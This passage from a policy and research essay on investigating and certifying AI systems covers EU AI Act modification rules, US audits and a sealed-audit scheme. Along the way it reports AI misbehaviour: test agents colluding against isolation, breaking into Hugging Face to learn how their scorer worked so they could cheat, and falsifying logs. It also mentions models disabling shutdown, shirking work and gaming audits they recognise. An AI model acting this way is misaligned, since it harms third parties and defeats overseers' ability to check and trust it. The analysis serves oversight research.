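The model could also have learned a flattering tone that it used everywhere, rather than learning to seek approval. These explanations imply different behavior when a user clearly wants harsh criticism, because a model that seeks approval would supply it and a model with a flattering habit would keep flattering. OpenAI could withdraw the update without knowing which explanation was right, but the answer would matter to anyone predicting how the same training would affect the next model.

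The EU's reporting duties did not yet apply when the flattery was discovered, and most flattering answers would not have led to any of the harms that must be reported anyway. The discovery did not depend on formal incident reports because users could see the flattery in their own conversations and compare notes. People affected by a hiring system lack this advantage, since a rejected applicant normally sees only one decision.

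### The attack on Hugging Face

Investigators had far more detailed records of an attack in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack happened during a test, not in deployment. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI was evaluating the models' hacking skills at the time. The case therefore shows what investigators can learn about a motive from records, but not how often products on the market behave this way.

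METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that errors in the test made impossible.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Agents that wanted only the answers would have had little reason to continue, so the agents' behavior helps distinguish the two motives. Their written reasoning supports the same conclusion.

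The records also help rule out an innocent mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, calls a harmful action a mistake if the system did not realize it was causing harm, and misalignment if it knowingly violated the user's intent. By this definition, agents' participation in the attack was misalignment. According to METR, they recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat.

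So many agents acting toward one end is more consistent behavior than the work by Hägele and colleagues would suggest for long tasks, but these models were newer than the ones in that work. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so an assessor can't count them as 700 independent observations of the same motive.

The evidence has other weaknesses. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though the falsifications METR found were small. The agreed scope excluded three questions a certifier would need answered: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. OpenAI had also locked away the main model after the attack, so METR could not rerun it under changed conditions.

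Commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, readers on the forum LessWrong objected to the investigation's narrow scope and to OpenAI's power to redact the report. They also objected to METR's reliance on GPT-5.6 to analyze the transcripts, because a version of that model had taken part in the incident. One reader quoted METR's example of an AI analyst that failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The criticism is strongest on the questions METR could not investigate. It is weaker against the conclusion about motive, which fits the agents' messages, their reasoning and what they did once they could produce the answers.

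The European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This last question bears most directly on motive, because METR could read the agents' reasoning, which future investigators may not be able to do. The number of incidents will be hard to interpret unless the Commission also learns how many tasks the agents performed.

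### Whether logs can reveal a motive

The Hugging Face investigation supports the view that detailed logs can show why a system acted as it did. Researchers who specialize in this problem are more cautious. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of alarming behavior that turned out to have more benign explanations. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. This looked like self-preservation, but the models stopped doing it when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

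These researchers use logs mainly to form hypotheses, which they then test by changing the situation. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on such investigations, requires several independent experiments to agree, because nobody can observe the true motive directly.

In one experiment described in the Alignment Forum post, researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking a small programming task that it could not complete properly without fixing many old errors. The model bypassed the errors in 13% of runs, and did so less often when there were fewer of them. When the researchers described the situation and asked for advice, it never recommended leaving the errors alone. The model therefore seems to have been avoiding work rather than misunderstanding the task. But it did not try to steer reviewers away from its shortcut, and the researchers found no substantial evidence that it knew the user would disapprove.

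A model's stated reasons can be incomplete. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email for a company whose main client used its product for mass surveillance. The model often added a warning, and removing the ethical content from the files cut the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%. But the rate also varied with the recipient, from 88% for the company's board to 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Concern about surveillance alone would not explain these differences. They suggest that the recipient's financial stake also mattered, which an investigator could not have learned from a log of one email.

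Because models' answers are partly random, investigators often can't reproduce an incident exactly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites an analysis that calls this a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. This limit matters less for questions about motive, because the comparison between recipients needed only the rate over many runs. Investigators still need the same model version, the original files and a good imitation of any outside services the agent used.

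Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping all this material. An agent's log can include a user's messages, browsing and account details. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the report and keeping complete ones for a limited time, with longer periods for riskier uses. They note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some Anthropic and OpenAI customers had agreements under which the companies stored no data. A pattern in rare failures may take months to appear, and by then the provider may have deleted the records of successful uses needed for comparison. The provider could reduce this problem by deleting the personal details but keeping counts of the relevant situations, such as deliveries with a neighbor's red door nearby.

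The volume of data is another obstacle. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyze some 1,300 long transcripts and the agents' messages, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, nobody could examine every use of a popular product, so investigators have to choose which records to read.

A review limited to records of reported harm will miss behavior that causes no visible harm. In the robot example, 9,000 of the 10,000 wrong deliveries caused no visible harm. OpenAI found calculator hacking by auditing conversations, and outside researchers exposed Volkswagen's software by measuring exhaust, so neither discovery required anyone to report an injury.

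A random sample of uses can fill part of this gap. Among 5,000 randomly chosen deliveries, the two goals would lead to different houses in about 50. The reporting system produced that many from a million deliveries, and the sample would not depend on who complained. Reports are still better for rare and severe failures. If the goals diverged only once in 100,000 deliveries, but every such mistake caused a death that someone reported, a million deliveries would lead to about ten reports, while a sample of 5,000 would probably include none of those mistakes.

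## When a certificate must be renewed

Under the EU AI Act, a provider needs a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification" to the system. A system can get much worse without such a modification. If a random sample of uses shows that it no longer behaves as it did in its assessment, that finding alone does not end the certification.

### The legal trigger

Article 3(23), which Ferrario quotes in full, sets three conditions, and a change must meet all of them:

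1. Someone changes the AI system after it has gone on sale or into use.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
3. The change affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or modifies the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

After a substantial modification, Article 43(4), in the European Commission's edition, requires a new conformity assessment, even if the provider sells no more copies and the system stays with its current deployer. Under *Recital 128* of the same edition, the modified system counts as a "new AI system". The recital covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, while the definition of substantial modification covers only changes that do affect it. A provider that has not yet tested an update could therefore need a new assessment under the recital's wording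 but not under the definition's. Recitals only guide interpretation, so the definition should prevail.

Article 43(4) also exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. A change is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. A hiring tool might, for example, adjust itself every month to recruiters' decisions, within documented limits on accuracy and on differences between men and women. For most uses in Annex III, no outsider approves those limits, because the provider carries out the assessment itself.

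A change in the environment alone does not require a new assessment, because nobody has changed the system. The credit model keeps its certification in a recession even as its error rate rises. Its provider must still monitor it and correct it if it stops complying, but the correction may be an unplanned change that requires a new assessment, so repairing the model can create more legal work than failing to notice the problem.

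In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, describes a hospital where this happens without any change in the outside world. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan in its original file, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives estimates that mean something different from those in its tests, and may miss patients who are getting worse. The first system's change was planned and nobody changed the second, so probably neither needs a new assessment.

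### A hiring tool with a new model

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the software to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyzes video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, because the purpose has changed and the original assessment covered neither the attendance data nor the video feature.

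The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and would have to get it through the assessment. The 2026 amending regulation (EUR-Lex) requires the original vendor to help by supplying technical documentation, known failure modes and targeted access for testing.

The other cases are harder. The retailer might use the unmodified software for all its vacancies, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. Each could change who gets an interview, even though lowering the cut-off doesn't alter any code or training data.

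In a further variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly affects its accuracy. CERRE says the answer depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. The exemption for learning systems seems a poor fit, since Recital 128 describes systems that adapt automatically, and here the vendor chose a new model. The vendor would have to rely on the general words "foreseen or planned". Three versions of its file would lead to different results:

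- **The file says nothing about replacing the model.** If the new model affects compliance, the vendor needs a new assessment.
- **The file names the successor model and includes its test results.** The vendor planned the change and needs no new assessment.
- **The file allows "newer versions of the model" that pass the vendor's own tests.** The vendor foresaw a replacement but could not know how this one would behave. The Act does not say whether that is enough.

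Providers have a reason to write the third kind of file, because few later changes would trigger a reassessment if the file were very broad. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who has to reassess what later.

Renewal also depends on someone noticing the change. If the company that hosts the model replaces it unannounced, the change could meet all the conditions for a substantial modification without the vendor knowing.

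It is also unclear how large an effect has to be. CERRE suggests looking for new functions that add risk, and for significant changes in performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. It also recommends lists of changes that do and do not count, like those EU authorities have published for medical software. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's *Blue Guide* to product law, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so requires new protective measures.

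Small updates can each fall below any such threshold but together exceed it. If a loss of one percentage point in accuracy counts as significant, ten updates that each lower accuracy by 0.3 points would reduce it by three points without triggering an assessment. As a safeguard, CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification.

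Sometimes there is no earlier assessment to use as a baseline. If a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, and the HR department gradually starts using it to compare candidates, nobody has modified anything on a particular day. AI agents raise a similar problem because they can adapt while running, for instance by storing memories. Nannini and colleagues list distinguishing expected adaptation from substantial modification among the main compliance problems for agents, and found no official guidance on it as of early 2026.

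### When a changed system is still the same system

Lawyers who ask whether an update creates a "new" system are asking a version of the Ship of Theseus puzzle from philosophy, in which sailors replace a ship's planks one by one until none of the original wood is left. If an object remains the same only while it has the same parts, the original ship no longer exists, and neither does any AI system after its first retraining.

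Ferrario instead adapts a theory by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas, who identify artifacts by what they are for and by the standards they have to meet in their setting. On this view, an AI system remains the same from one time to another if three things stay the same:

- its function, such as sorting emergency patients by priority;
- its trustworthiness profile, the list of requirements for working properly, such as accuracy, fairness and useful explanations;
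- its trustworthiness level, a single measure of how well it meets those requirements.

In Ferrario's triage example, the provider also added fairness constraints and a new type of explanation, which changed the profile. Unless the provider had planned these changes, they produced a different system, even though the provider insisted it was the same.

Function and profile in Ferrario's criterion correspond closely to the Act's intended purpose and requirements. The third condition, trustworthiness level, has no precise counterpart in the Act, so the criterion and the Act give different results when the environment changes. If new kinds of patients make an untouched system less accurate, its trustworthiness level falls and it is no longer the same system under Ferrario's criterion, even though it has not been modified under the Act's definition.

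Taken literally, the criterion is too strict to use as a trigger for renewal, because measured performance varies a little every week. A regulator would have to set a tolerance and decide whether better explanations can offset lower accuracy in the combined measure. Ferrario offers the theory as a way to open such judgments to inspection, not as a tested procedure.

Ferrario also asks when two copies in use at the same time count as one system. If one of the twelve hospitals with the triage system finds a fault after its engineers have changed its copy, someone has to decide whether the other eleven copies need the same repair, and whether test results from one copy still apply to the rest. The Act has no criterion for deciding this for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools.

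### Change plans and yearly audits in the United States

Under a 2022 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize a medical device together with a plan for changing it. Under the agency's guidance for AI, this predetermined change control plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the plan can release those changes without another application. For instance, software that finds fractures in X-rays could come with a plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds at least 92% of fractures in a separate test set.

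The FDA's approach resembles the EU exemption for planned changes, but the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas a vendor of hiring software in the EU approves its own. The FDA's review makes it much harder for a manufacturer to pass off an open-ended promise to install "newer versions" as a plan. However, the tests in the plan will still miss some problems, and the manufacturer will apply those tests to every later version.

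Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, so an employer that keeps using a tool must renew the audit every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

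A yearly audit takes place whether or not anyone admits to a change, and auditors normally use data from actual hiring, so a new mix of applicants can affect the result. However, a year is a long time for software that depends on a hosted model. In the repeated audit described earlier, GPT-4.1's overall pattern of preferences changed within a year while its identifier stayed the same.

New York's law also sets no minimum ratio and does not require the auditor to check whether the tool selects people who do the job well. A tool that favors applicants who resemble earlier hires would produce a poor ratio if most of those hires were men. If the hires were evenly split between men and women but had all attended the same few universities, the audit might not reveal the tool's preference.

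### A claim with an expiry date

Under *Article 44* of the EU AI Act (European Commission edition), a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products. Extending it requires a reassessment, and the body can also suspend or withdraw it. But a hiring tool assessed by its own provider has no such certificate to renew.

deVadoss proposes a much shorter-lived object in *Conformance as a Distribution*. Instead of certifying that a system complies, the certificate would make a statistical claim with fixed terms. For a hiring tool, it might state that one exact combination of model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits fails in less than 5% of cases, when 70% of applicants are graduates and 30% are in mid-career. The claim would hold for the next 10,000 applications. It would lapse earlier if a monitor raised an alarm or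 anyone changed the configuration, and a named fallback, such as human recruiters, would then take over.

Any change to the configuration, including replacing the model, would count as a substantial modification. The expiry date covers the case the Act's trigger omits, where the system stays the same but its surroundings change.

With the paper's default settings, an audit has 400 cases, and the system passes if it fails at most 11. The rest of the proposal deals with people or systems that have reasons to distort the result.

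**Declaring an easy mix.** A company could claim that it will receive mostly easy cases. deVadoss would have a platform that sees the real traffic, such as a cloud service, charge a penalty that grows on average with

Σ (declared share − actual share)², summed over contexts.

If the actual mix is 70% graduates and the company declares 90%, the sum is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If it declares 71%, the sum is only 0.0002. Small exaggerations therefore incur almost no penalty, and deVadoss proves that when a slight exaggeration improves the chance of passing, no finite penalty makes complete honesty the best strategy. But small exaggerations also do little to hide that a system is over the limit. In 500 simulated markets, systems that were over the limit passed 45.7% of the time without a penalty. With a penalty weight ten times the value of the certificate, they passed 0.21% of the time, almost the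 same as under honest declarations.

**Recognizing the audit.** The auditor chooses cases at random from future live traffic and publishes a code that fixes the list without revealing it. Reviewers judge the outcomes later, and the auditor then reveals the list so that anyone can check it against the code. The system may still suspect a test, but it has no more reason to suspect one in the audited cases than in the others. Suppose a system fails in 6% of real cases and cuts its failures by 60% when it recognizes an audit. In an ordinary audit, it would wrongly pass 8.7% of the time if it recognized half the cases and 74% of the time if it recognized all of them. With the hidden list, the rate stays at 0.2%.

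**Trying again and again.** Every renewal is another chance for a bad system to pass by luck. One solution is to halve the permitted chance of error each time, but this soon demands nearly perfect results. Another, called alpha-investing, treats the permitted error as a budget that each test draws on and each pass partly refills. deVadoss compared them with simply repeating the same test, over 24 renewals in which about 30% of systems had a failure rate exactly at the limit:

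| Rule | Acceptable systems that passed | Sequences with at least one wrong pass | Approximate share of passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted error each time | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Repeat the same test | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

Plain repetition did slightly better than alpha-investing on every measure here. The argument for alpha-investing is that it keeps the last figure below 5% regardless of the quality of the systems submitted. If nearly all the systems were bad, most passes under plain repetition could be wrong.

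An audit can miss a high failure rate in a small group. If a system fails in 2% of cases in general but in 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of users, it passes a 400-case audit 85% of the time. Certifying the group separately takes 312 cases from that group, or about 31,200 cases in all if the auditor samples each group in proportion to its size.

### Counting failures and forgetting the fallback

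Withdrawing a system has a cost too. Let the system fail at rate *p*₁, let the fallback fail at a lower rate *p*f, and let the fallback cost an extra *f* per case, measured in units of one failure. Over *T* cases, withdrawal avoids (*p*₁ − *p*f) · *T* failures and costs *f* · *T*, so it reduces the total loss only if

*f* < *p*₁ − *p*f.

Suppose a hiring tool's failure rate has risen to 8%, while recruiters fail in 5% of cases. Each failure costs €100, and each human review costs an extra €4. Over 1,000 applications, withdrawing the tool avoids 30 failures worth €3,000 but costs €4,000 in recruiters' time. An authority that counted only failures would record an improvement. deVadoss proves that any measure based only on failures favors withdrawal whenever the fallback fails less often, however expensive the fallback is. In one of the simulations, withdrawing on an alarm cut failures from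 about 220 to 41, but it increased the total loss once the loss from using the fallback for a case exceeded 0.19 times the loss from a failure.

The proof is simple and correct, but using it requires putting a price on each failure. The employer should not set that price, because it pays the recruiters while a wrongly rejected applicant suffers much of the harm from a failure. Where failures kill people, an authority may reasonably refuse to weigh them against money at all.

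All the numerical evidence in the paper comes from simulations, which deVadoss designed after drafting the theorems. deVadoss tested no language model or working product. The simulations therefore show how large the effects are under chosen assumptions, but they are not independent evidence that the scheme would work. deVadoss proposes a trial on a real software agent with at least twenty renewals.

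*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) describes a variant in which computers could check and revoke the permission. A system would receive scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and would need to reach a threshold on each. A digitally signed certificate would state where the system may run, for what purpose and until when. Hospitals and insurers could look up whether the certificate was still valid, and the issuer could revoke it after a serious incident or evidence of drift. News of a revocation would spread quickly, but someone would still have to discover the reason for it, and an "alignment" score can be no more reliable than the tests used to produce it.

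### Cost, uncertainty, delay and judges

If a certificate must be renewed after every change, a provider that updates weekly needs 52 audits a year. At 400 cases each, that is 20,800 judgments, or nearly 3,500 hours at ten minutes per case. Monthly updates would reduce this to 800 hours. The *Blue Guide* allows a manufacturer to skip tests of aspects that a modification does not affect, which saves a lot of testing for a machine with a new motor. This helps less with a learned system, because retraining to fix one behavior can alter others that seem unrelated.

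CERRE worries that a broad definition would discourage providers from improving their systems, and wants it to exclude routine updates. The present vagueness is also a problem, because two vendors could make the same update and reach opposite conclusions in good faith. If a provider moves some users to a new version to compare it with the old one, an authority could treat the trial as research or as the release of a modified system. A rule that any change counts would be clear, but correcting a typo in a prompt would be treated the same as introducing a new model.

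Delay is the most serious objection when the update fixes a security hole. A sealed audit needs live cases, so it cannot finish before the new version is in use. For a tool that handles 2,000 applications a month, an audit of every fifth case takes a month, plus the time needed to learn the outcomes. Keeping the old version for that month would leave the hole open, and switching to human recruiters might be expensive. It seems better to let emergency fixes take effect at once under a provisional certificate that lapses unless the audit follows by a fixed date. A provider could list such fixes in its original file as planned changes, though an outsider should then check that the provider uses this category only for emergencies.

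Independent judging may be the hardest condition to meet. deVadoss acknowledges that a company can corrupt the sealed audit if it controls the judging, and that the system must not be able to observe which cases reviewers are examining. Independent judging seems feasible for software with checkable outputs, such as code that must pass tests. It is much harder to establish whether a hiring tool rejected a good applicant, because the employer holds the records and never sees the rejected person at work.

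### What renewal catches

The effect of a renewal depends on what starts it and on which cases the examiner uses:

| Failure | New assessment after a substantial modification | The original test, repeated yearly | Sealed audit of live cases before expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the system | Yes, if the change is known, unplanned and affects compliance | Yes, if the test covers the changed behavior | Yes, if failures become common enough |
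| The environment changes | No trigger | No | Yes, if failures become common enough |
| The system changes its environment | No trigger | No | Finds the errors but not their cause |
| The system recognizes tests | No trigger | No | Largely |
| The system learned a wrong goal | No trigger | No | Only if the goals diverge in sampled cases and the judges notice |

The original test is weakest in the last row. If the model has not changed and always gives the same answer to the same input, rerunning the test must produce the same pass, so it adds no information. New cases of the same kind would not reveal the goal either, as the CoinRun example showed. Ten annual certificates would then look like a long safety record but rest on one piece of evidence.

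A sealed audit does better because real use may include situations that the first test left out. But suppose the two goals lead to different actions in one case out of 1,000. An audit of 400 cases has only a 33% chance of including such a case. If it includes one and the system fails it, the system still passes the audit, because the limit allows 11 failures. The examiner would have to read that failure individually and ask what the system had been trying to do.

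A renewal test meant to detect wrong goals in a system would need cases that the earlier tests did not contain. For the hiring tool, the examiner could look for attributes that nearly all the successful applicants in the old test shared, such as a degree from one of a few universities, and write applications from strong candidates without them. An expiry date gives the examiner a regular opportunity to do this, but the certificate's terms would have to require new cases each time.
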